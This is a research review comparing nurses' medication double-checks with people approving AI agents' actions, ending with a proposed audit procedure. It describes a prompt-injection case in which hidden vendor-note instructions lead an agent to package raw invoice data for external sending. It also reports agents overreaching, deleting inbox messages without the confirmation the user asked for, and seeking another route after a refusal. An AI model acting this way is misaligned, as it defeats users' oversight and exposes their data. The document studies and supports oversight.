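The researchers looked for social loafing, which means putting in less effort when working with others. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. If that applies to the 73% they found alone, they found only about 58% as first checkers. The second check raised the total to 67%, still less than the 73% found by nurses checking alone. This supports the English safety officer's worry that each nurse relies on the other's check.

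Even these enforced checks fell well short of statistical independence. If two nurses each missed 33.7% of errors independently of each other, they would together miss about 11%. The pairs missed 22.3%. The THERP formula can turn this into a degree of dependence, *a*:

0.223 ÷ 0.337 = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.337, so *a* ≈ 0.49.

That is almost exactly THERP's "high dependence", the level expected if the second checker followed the first on half of the checks. The nurses may have copied each other, but reduced effort or planted errors that were hard for everyone to spot would produce the same result.

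The independent double-check took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines (interval 2.1 to 7.8 minutes). The researchers concluded that it may be unsuitable as a universal rule, and that hospitals might gain more by improving single checks. The team argues more forcefully against mandatory double-checking in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, published in Hospital + Healthcare. "Ineffective" is too strong for the results among experienced nurses, whose share of missed errors fell from 37% to 18%. The trial provides more support for using double-checks selectively than for abandoning them.

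However, the Sydney observations showed that requiring independent checks doesn't ensure that they happen. The requirement therefore probably has a smaller benefit than the trial measured.

### Randomised trials on real wards

Koyama and colleagues also found two randomised trials in which nurses gave medicines to real patients. The researchers planted no errors in either trial, so they had to find the errors that nurses made.

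The larger one, published in 1992, is the geriatric trial that estimated the time saved by single-checking. Over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses, it recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, so double-checking prevented about one recorded error per 1,160 doses. The trial estimated that double-checking took 17 extra hours per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours of nursing time for each recorded error prevented. The time per actual error prevented was probably lower, because the researchers relied on charts and incident reports, which miss most errors. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the staff knew that researchers were counting.

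In the other trial, published in 2016, nurses gave 5,238 insulin injections. Double-checking was associated with 28% lower odds of an error, but after the researchers accounted for repeated injections by the same nurse, the reduction was 15% and no longer statistically significant. The researchers also relied on nurses' anonymous reports of their own errors in the double-check group, but searched medical records for errors in the single-check group. People report few of their own errors, so this difference probably made double-checking look better than it was.

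The reviewers rated only 3 of the 13 studies as good quality and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces administration errors more than single-checking does. No study had measured harm to patients. The reviewers searched for studies up to October 2018, so they did not include the Sydney observations or the 2026 trial. The trial strengthens the case that a second person can find more errors, but because it was a simulation, it does not settle whether double-checking reduces errors more than single-checking on real wards.

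### Approving an agent's actions over a simulated day

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments on people who approve the actions of AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and 7 went beyond them.

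One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. Each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount, and did not recommend an answer. The group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%).

| Action beyond the assigned task | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) |
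| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) |

Participants allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, so they did not approve requests blindly. The 40.3% depends heavily on the airport call, which many people would welcome. Without that call, they approved 32% of the overreaching actions.

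An approval is also not necessarily a mistake, because "overreach" here means that nobody had asked for the action, and someone may decide that travel insurance is worth $12. Yan therefore asked participants beforehand what they would want an assistant to do in similar cases. In one of the other groups, 56 of the requests for overreaching actions were for something the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them (43%). Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but this is stronger evidence of poor checking than the overall rate.

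That group of 35 people had set standing rules telling the assistant whether to go ahead, ask first or never act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the assistant asked about (67%). In the group that approved every action separately, 40% of overreaching actions went ahead. Comparing these two rates is slightly unfair, since people who chose "never" didn't receive those requests, but even counting all 245 overreaching actions in the group with standing rules, 60% went ahead.

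Yan could not establish why. Setting rules may have made people feel protected when the requests arrived, or choosing "ask" may have made approving seem like the natural next step. Participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling did not indicate how much they blocked.

In a third group of 44 people, an AI model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven overreaching ones. This group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18 requests, though the difference could be chance. Cutting the number of requests should have helped if people approve carelessly mainly because they get too many, but it did not noticeably improve their judgement in a session this short.

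### One dangerous command in a coding session

The largest formal test comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approval requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

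The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a model reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers approved, and allowed 6 that testers refused.

Anthropic used this result, along with others, to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. The company therefore had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly, and it designed the system that did better. The count may still be right, but outsiders can't easily check it because Anthropic's account does not list the commands, describe the testers' experience, or report how often they refused harmless requests.

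The 13.6% is difficult to interpret without the refusal rate for harmless requests. If testers refused about 13% of all requests, they could not tell the dangerous command from the rest. If they refused only 3%, as users of the product do in ordinary work, they recognised at least some of the danger. Similarly, auto mode's 89% does not account for any safe commands it also blocked.

The test environment may also have made people less careful, because the paid testers weren't risking their own work. A developer who lets an agent delete files from her own project could lose weeks of work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. It is unclear which effect was larger.

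Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue could explain the decline, but if testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests, that would account for some of it. Choosing the command's position at random in advance would largely avoid this problem if few testers stopped before reaching it, but Anthropic does not say how it chose the position.

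Anthropic still recommends human review of the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers rely on. Its experiment does not test whether people check such changes more carefully than other changes.

### A browser game with a clock

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. In more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats.

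Despite its size, this is weak evidence about how often people catch dangerous commands at work. Players chose a game about spotting threats, and many probably came from Hacker News, a technology forum where it had attracted attention. The total counts plays instead of people, so one person could contribute dozens. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than a developer would normally see, and a mistake froze the game for a few seconds. The author decided what counted as a threat and acknowledges that this was not an academic study. Players disagreed about some commands, including one that displays a settings file, which contains passwords on some computers and nothing sensitive on others.

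The average also obscures a good deal of indiscriminate clicking. Players approved everything in 7% of plays. They caught every threat in 35% of plays, but they did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands in only 21% of plays.

The game is more useful for comparing kinds of command, because players faced all of them under the same conditions. They missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the computer, but 35% of those that exceeded the agent's task by, for example, reading stored passwords. They did worst with ordinary-looking commands that ran a hidden script. Like the nurses with the wrong dose, players had to look beyond the item in front of them to catch these. For one such command, the agent's history, displayed just above the request, showed that the script sent data to an outside server, yet players approved the command 65% of the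 time. Across three commands of this kind, they missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran outside code.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time, probably because it looked like the destructive ones.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* that supervision can help. They built 16 websites, each with a different "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people into choices they might not otherwise make. One had a pre-ticked box to share the user's data, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched Operator, an AI agent from OpenAI, do the other eight. They could stop it if they disagreed with what it was doing.

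Tang and colleagues write that in 14 of the 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent than when working alone, but their results table shows an improvement in only 10. In four of the other tasks, everyone avoided the manipulation whether alone or supervising, and in the remaining two, supervisors did worse. Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% when supervising. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could change a result by about nine percentage points.

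This comparison doesn't show how much the supervisors contributed, because the baseline is people working without an agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation about 98% of the time in the 11 tasks the agent could handle, but only 54% of the time in the five where it asked, which depended most on the supervisor's decision. People working without the agent avoided the manipulation even less often in those five tasks, 33% of the time, perhaps because nothing prompted them to stop and look.

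The supervisors' method also inflated their success. They watched recordings, so they lost nothing by stopping the agent, and many stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. They could therefore avoid a manipulation without noticing it. They reported noticing slightly fewer dark patterns than people working alone did, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected.

### What realism, time pressure and planted errors do to the results

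| Experiment | Planted problems | Time pressure | Caught or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglass and colleagues, double-check drug | Two in one scenario | Simulated emergency | 33% of wrong doses, 100% of wrong vials |
| March 2026 trial, independent double-check | 640 chances to find an error in 1,160 doses | Two-hour session | 78% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | No deadline | 60% |
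| Anthropic, manual approval | One request per session | None reported | 14% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% of commands | Clock and penalties | About two-thirds |
| Tang and colleagues, supervising | One in every task | None, as viewers could pause | 85% |

People caught the smallest share in Anthropic's test, where dangerous items were rarest. This fits the idea that people stop looking for things they rarely find. But the testers refused only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before most of the routine requests, so rarity within the session can't explain a rate that low. The testers may have already been in the habit of not looking, cared little about a test environment, or found technical commands harder to judge than Yan's plain descriptions.

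Time pressure explains the differences less well. Players of the browser game were timed and caught far more than Anthropic's testers, though they also knew they were looking for threats. Yan's participants had no deadline, but those who approved every action averaged only about eight seconds on each. None of these studies varied only the time available, so they can't show how much a deadline matters.

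Nurses might catch more or fewer errors in a more realistic experiment. In a two-hour simulation, they will probably start to expect errors after finding the first few, which makes them more alert than on a quiet ward. But they also know that no child will receive the wrong dose, which may make them less careful. Researchers could plant fewer errors so that nurses expect them less, but they would then need many more nurses or much longer sessions.

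The share of planted items also affects how often a refusal is correct. Yan's first group refused about 60% of overreaching actions and 6% of necessary ones. Because 7 of the 18 actions were overreaching, about 87% of the group's refusals were correct. If only one action in 1,000 were overreaching and people kept refusing at the same rates, that share would fall to about 1%. Most people would probably respond to so many mistaken refusals by refusing less often, and would then catch less than 60% of the overreaching actions.

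## Watching people approve the actions of AI agents

Very few researchers have watched people supervise AI agents. The two most detailed projects observed 41 people in total, while the Sydney study of double-checking followed 298 nurses. Neither project counted approval requests or recorded how many of them people examined before answering, and no one appears to have published a rate for this based on observation. Companies that sell agents have far larger records, but these mostly show what people clicked, not what they looked at.

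### Thirteen developers at work

In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 developers for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. The developers had 3 to 25 years of professional experience. They brought their own tasks, eight of which came from their jobs, and thought aloud as they worked with their usual agents.

Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made to the code, and also ran tests from the command line or tried out the program. Three others, all on unfamiliar tasks, told the agent what they needed and did not necessarily read the code it wrote. They judged its work mainly by its decisions and by how the program behaved. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain how the existing program worked.

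People may check more carefully when they know the subject, though with so few participants the evidence is only suggestive. Huang and colleagues write that all nine careful reviewers were working in their own field, but elsewhere they list one of the nine among those on unfamiliar tasks.

Two of the three who did not necessarily read the code still refused to let the agent install extra software packages. These refusals are the study's closest evidence of how people answer approval requests. They fit the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which careful code review was not reliably associated with careful approval of actions.

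The developers took particular care over plans. Of the eleven who were building something new, eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft from the agent, and one wrote a plan and asked the agent to polish it. The two longest plans had 70 and 71 steps, but neither developer let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across the group, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt. Developers who have written the plan know what should happen next before they see what the agent did, so their check is more independent than one based on the agent's own summary.

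Agents still took some unwanted actions. Eight developers said that agents might do more than they asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections of code or installing unnecessary packages. One of the nine careful reviewers disliked that the agent kept changing things "without me actually understanding what's going on". Another developer was annoyed when the agent modified a file he was editing.

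Nine out of 13 is 69%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. The developers were also explaining their work to researchers who asked questions throughout, which probably made them more careful than usual. Huang and colleagues did not plant errors or search the code for mistakes the reviewers had missed, so the study does not show how well the developers checked.

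No researcher is present when people make recordings for other purposes. Chou, Jiang and colleagues, as summarised by Huang and colleagues, analysed livestreams of "vibe coding", in which people largely trust the AI instead of reviewing its code. Waiting for the AI took up more than 20% of streaming time. One person who was not a professional developer pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI without trying to understand them. However, livestreamers also have an audience, and may choose sessions that are entertaining to watch.

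### Wrong results that people accepted

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. The agent could browse the web, run code and handle files through Magentic-UI, an interface that shows the agent's plan, a log of its actions and screenshots. Magentic-UI also asks for approval before an action that cannot be undone.

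In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

| Task | Wrong results | Typical or only problem |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 | The log reported three items added, but the cart had gained only two |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
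| Compare annual passes with daily tickets for an aquarium | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a child's price that it could not find |

People sometimes check an agent's work and still end up with a wrong result. The agent guessed the child's price in six of the aquarium runs, and three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Someone who received five of the six tuna recipes noticed that one was missing and thought five was probably good enough. An observer who recorded only whether people looked at the result would have counted all of these as completed checks.

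Four participants wanted more options when the agent stopped to ask for approval, because they could only accept or reject its proposal. Someone who mostly agrees with a proposal may approve it despite a reservation if rejecting it seems likely to stop the work.

In the second study, participants judged whether the answers from finished tasks were correct. They could read the full log and one of three experimental summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, or a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Across all three, 36 of 69 judgements of wrong answers were correct, compared with 33 of 36 judgements of right answers. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences between the tasks may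 explain part of the checklist's higher score.

The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process looked reasonable. Six of the 12 said this, including one who wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". But a sensible method can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. Four people were reassured by the summary's evidence for the answer. Some overlooked important details, for example by not opening every screenshot.

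People who judge an agent's answer by the agent's own account of its work are making a primed check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company tried to avoid this in auto mode, its automatic reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to allow something dangerous. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool output, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

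A human reviewer would struggle to work this way, because they usually need some account of the agent's steps to follow what happened. But long explanations can also hinder understanding. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies on this, including *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), a think-aloud study of 31 people using commercial agents.

### A faster interface that found no more errors

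For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant part of the log and the matching screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

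| Result | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to find a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages the researchers report. Participants found the same number of wrong answers with each interface. The small difference in overall accuracy came from their mistakenly rejecting two right answers with the ordinary log and none with the new interface.

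The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a company could have caught some errors by rechecking the answers that people doubted. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed. They had prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's log, so any requirement wrongly recorded there as met also got a tick.

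These results are tentative because people accepted only 11 wrong answers with each interface. The 95% interval for the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations, which barely excludes zero. The interval for the time saved in finding errors includes zero.

Participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers even though their only job was to judge whether the answers were right. People would probably check less closely in ordinary work, and several participants said they would want a lighter check in everyday life. The study provides only indirect evidence about how well people judge a single action before it happens, because participants were judging finished answers.

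### Screen recordings and eye tracking

Other studies from 2026 use methods that could work for approval requests, though they do not appear to have used them that way. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) recorded people's screens during three 15-minute tasks with a coding agent, then spent about 20 minutes testing how well they understood the project. During the test, participants could look through the existing material but could not give the agent new instructions. Such a test can show whether someone took in what the agent did. The study did not ask participants to think aloud, so talking through their decisions could not have made them more careful.

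In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), researchers replayed an earlier agent run from saved records and asked regular users of agents to review it. This method lets researchers compare how several people check the same actions, whereas each developer in the study by Huang and colleagues worked on a different task. But the agent had already finished, so the participants' decisions could not affect what it did.

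Cockpit observers had to judge where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads, but an eye tracker could show whether a developer's gaze reached the command in an approval request. No published study seems to have tracked people's eyes as they answered an agent's requests. The closest recent example is *An Eye for Trust* (2026), in which 37 people fixed software bugs with help from either another person or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Earlier eye-tracking studies examined how developers review code.

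Even someone who reads a whole request may not learn enough to decide whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative, so at least six involved both problems. A request to run a Python setup script, for example, can look routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they cannot show how often people make such approvals without harm.

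### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced on 24 March. In August, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either figure, but if they are comparable, the share of requests that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. This does not show that users became less careful. Claude may have made fewer bad requests by August, and some users had switched to auto mode by then, so the people still answering requests may have been different.

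The approval rate also excludes actions the agent no longer had to ask permission for. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python script, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with requests turned off.

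Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual requests, and the developers in the study by Huang and colleagues did put considerable effort into planning. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one can be a normal way to ask for a change. People rarely have a reason to refuse a request to run a routine test.

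Anthropic also compared the harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions with auto mode. The sessions were from May and June, had been flagged by its safety systems, and came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model assessed how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

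This comparison is more informative than an approval rate because it covers what happened after people approved actions. However, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The result also depends on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

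### Why a high approval rate does not measure scrutiny

If nearly all approval requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all of them. If 3% deserve refusal, for example, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, the same rate as someone who refuses 3% at random without reading any.

Let *h* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *m* the share of these that the person mistakenly approves, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. Then

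approval rate = *h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *f*).

The approval rate depends on three unknown numbers, so very different reviewers can have the same rate. Each reviewer below answers 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Requests that deserve refusal | Of these, refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |
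| Catches half the bad requests | 10 | 5 | 25 | 97% |
| Catches none | 5 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

An approval rate limits how many bad requests people can have caught, because they cannot catch more than they refuse. If 10% of requests deserved refusal and people refused only 3%, at least 70% of the bad requests got through. If only 1% deserved refusal, they could have caught every bad request. A high approval rate is therefore evidence of poor checking only when other evidence shows that more requests deserved refusal than people refused.

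Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably safe, but argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively". Many may well be, but the company's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of this. The approval rate adds little, because careful users could also have produced it.

The share of bad requests in ordinary use is unknown. Other companies run their own agents on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API), and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through it are irreversible. This estimate does not apply directly to approval requests, because Claude Code may ask more often about risky actions, and a reversible action can still be harmful. But if bad requests are about that rare, most refusals must be for reasons other than danger, such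 as wanting the agent to try another approach.

For the same reason, a falling approval rate could mean that people had become more careful or that the agent had started to make worse requests.

### Less care or a different kind of oversight

Anthropic also found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

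One interpretation is that people become less careful as they get used to the agent. Some developers say this has happened to them, and pilots can become less careful with checklists in the same way.

Anthropic instead describes a "shift in users' oversight strategy". New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs correcting. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, which usually requires some understanding of what it is doing. Dhanorkar and colleagues described developers setting limits and making plans in advance, which an approval log would also omit.

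But an interruption is not always a sign of careful monitoring. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, they already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified these reasons, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from reading the sessions to confirm them.

The rise in interruptions could also come from experienced users giving the agent longer tasks, which would leave more time in each turn for an interruption. Someone who interrupts once every 20 minutes will interrupt a larger share of 10-minute turns than of one-minute turns, even if they watch both equally closely. Comparing interruptions per minute would be fairer, but Anthropic does not report that rate.

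It also does not report interruption rates separately for sessions with and without manual approval. Anthropic's interpretation holds only if the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt more. But the overall figures would look the same if these people hardly ever interrupted and the increase came from experienced users who still approved actions by hand.

Surveys and interviews give Anthropic's interpretation only limited support. Among the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, those who gave agents more autonomy in an activity often reported approving more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Most of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents run. Neither group is necessarily typical of heavy Claude Code users, but both results weaken the assumption that people replace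 approvals with close monitoring.

It is also unclear whether individual users change with experience. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask about each action, so some people may have just taken a while to change the setting.

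People may also intervene less because the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have had less to correct.

On its API, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, people stop checking each step when the work is hardest to follow, though they may still monitor it in other ways.

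Each interpretation is probably true of some users. If an action is easy to undo, such as an edit to a file with saved versions, an attentive person who interrupts late may lose little. But an interruption cannot replace a required check before an irreversible action. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder or send an email in far less time.

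## How to audit human sign-off on agent actions by observation

An organisation could adapt observation methods from cockpits and hospital wards to find out whether its staff check an agent's actions before approving them. Nobody appears to have published an audit that applies all of these methods to approval requests, so the complete procedure is a proposal.

| Step | Borrowed from | Untested with agents |
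|---|---|---|
| Write down what a proper check of each action type involves | Hospital lists of double-checking steps and airline manuals | Whether experts agree on what an approver should look at |
| Turn the list into a coding form | The Sydney categories of independent, primed, and incomplete or absent checks | Whether coders can recognise these on a screen |
| Choose sessions by risk and at random | Sampling of many crews and nurses | How similar one person's approvals are to each other |
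| Record with consent and without disciplinary use | LOSA agreements | Whether people behave normally while software records their screen |
| Have two coders score a share of the sessions | Reliability tests of observers on wards | How often the coders agree |
| Resolve disputes in a roundtable | LOSA | Whether written rules are detailed enough to settle them |
| Interview approvers about selected moments | Ward studies that combine observation with interviews | Whether people remember a decision that took a few seconds |
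| Report the observed rate beside the documented rate | Comparisons of signatures with observed checks in Derbyshire | Whether approval logs cover every action that needed a check |

### Defining a proper check

A vague definition of the required check can let a dangerous request through. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver who checks only those will miss the raw invoice rows.

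An organisation might start with a list like this:

| Action | What the approver should look at first |
|---|---|
| Delete a folder | The folder's contents, and whether there is a backup |
| Run a script | The script itself and any other script it starts |
| Send a file outside the organisation | The recipient, the file's contents, and any limits the user set on sharing |
| Install a software package | Its exact name, its publisher, and whether the task needs it |
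| Change a live system | The exact command, the change that the organisation agreed to, and how to reverse it |

The list should cover only the agent's actions, and not its finished code, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate thing to review.

Some experienced approvers and a security specialist could each write a list of required checks, then compare their lists. If they can't agree on what a proper check of a deletion involves, coders probably won't agree on whether they saw one. The list also needs an exception for things the approver already knows. For example, a developer who wrote a script ten minutes ago doesn't need to open it again unless the agent has changed it since.

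### The coding form

For each request, the coder compares the recording with the list and chooses a code.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Full | The approver looked at every required item before answering |
| Partial | The approver looked at some of the required items |
| None | The approver answered without looking at any of them |
| After execution | The action ran before the approver answered |
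| Cannot tell | The recording does not show enough to decide |
| Primed (added to "full" or "partial") | The agent's own summary was on the screen before the approver looked at the evidence |

Priming is an additional mark because an approver can read the agent's summary and still look at everything on the list. If "primed" replaced "full", the results would not distinguish that approver from one who read the summary and stopped halfway.

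The "after execution" code is needed because software does not always make an agent wait for an answer. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". Her instruction was only text for the model to follow. An action can also run before sign-off when people sign off in a separate system. For example, someone may complete a change ticket in the afternoon for a command that ran in the morning.

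The coder should also record how much the approver allowed. Salerno and colleagues note that some coding tools distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a whole session. If the organisation's rule requires a check of every deletion, later deletions under a session-wide permission count as unchecked unless the approver looks at them too. The coder should also keep observing after a refusal, because agents often look for another way to do what was refused and may achieve the same result with a different command.

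Coders should take commands and times from a log that the agent cannot edit. Hossain and colleagues' system records the agent's actions and never relies on the agent's description of them.

### Choosing and recording sessions

A random sample of sessions is needed to estimate how often people do proper checks, but it may contain very few dangerous actions. The organisation can add an extra sample of high-risk sessions, as long as it does not simply pool the two. Suppose risky requests make up 5% of all requests but half of those observed, and approvers fully check 70% of the risky requests and 30% of the others. The pooled rate would be 50%, but the rate across all the organisation's requests would be

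0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 30% = 32%.

The sample should include many people, since repeated observations of the same person add little information. It should also include sessions where someone has turned off approval requests. An action that ran without a request is a missed check if the organisation's rule required one, even though there is no sign-off to observe.

LOSA's safeguards are a good basis for the recording agreement: staff take part voluntarily, their representatives help to run the audit, and managers never see results that identify anyone. Screen recordings need further protection because they can capture passwords, customer records and private messages. An outside group could store them and delete them after coding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that monitoring people's oversight is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers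 could later use the data to evaluate performance. If staff expect this, they will follow procedures more closely than usual while being recorded, as pilots do in front of an examiner.

Auditors can use approval logs to test for an observer effect, which LOSA has no way to do. The software can record how long the same people take to answer approval requests, and how often they refuse, in sessions with and without screen recording. If they typically take nine seconds during the audit and four at other times, the observed rate of checking is probably higher than the usual rate. Similar times would be reassuring but not conclusive, because people could pay more attention when observed without taking longer.

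### Scoring and interviews

Two coders should score perhaps a fifth of the sessions independently and report their kappa for each code. Agreement may be high on "none" and low on "partial", and an overall kappa would not show this. The coders should not know whether an action later caused damage, since knowing could lead them to rate the approver's check as worse than it was.

A roundtable of approvers, a security specialist and someone who knows the agent software can then use the written list to settle the disputed cases. Unlike a LOSA roundtable, this group can replay the recording and add skipped checks that the coders overlooked. If the list does not cover a case, the group should leave that case out of the count and revise the list before the next audit.

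The interviews should take place the same day if possible. The interviewer can play the recording up to the approval request, pause it, and ask what the approver thought the command would do. Asking before playing the rest gives the approver less chance to reconstruct an answer from what happened next. Some of the approvals discussed should be chosen at random, so that an interview does not imply that someone made a mistake. The interviewer should also ask about cases that the coders could not classify.

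An approver's answer may explain why she skipped a step, but coders should not change a "none" to a "full" based on that answer. She may sincerely believe she opened a file when the recording shows she did not. If she says she already knew what was in the file, the coders can look for evidence of that earlier in the session.

### A worked audit

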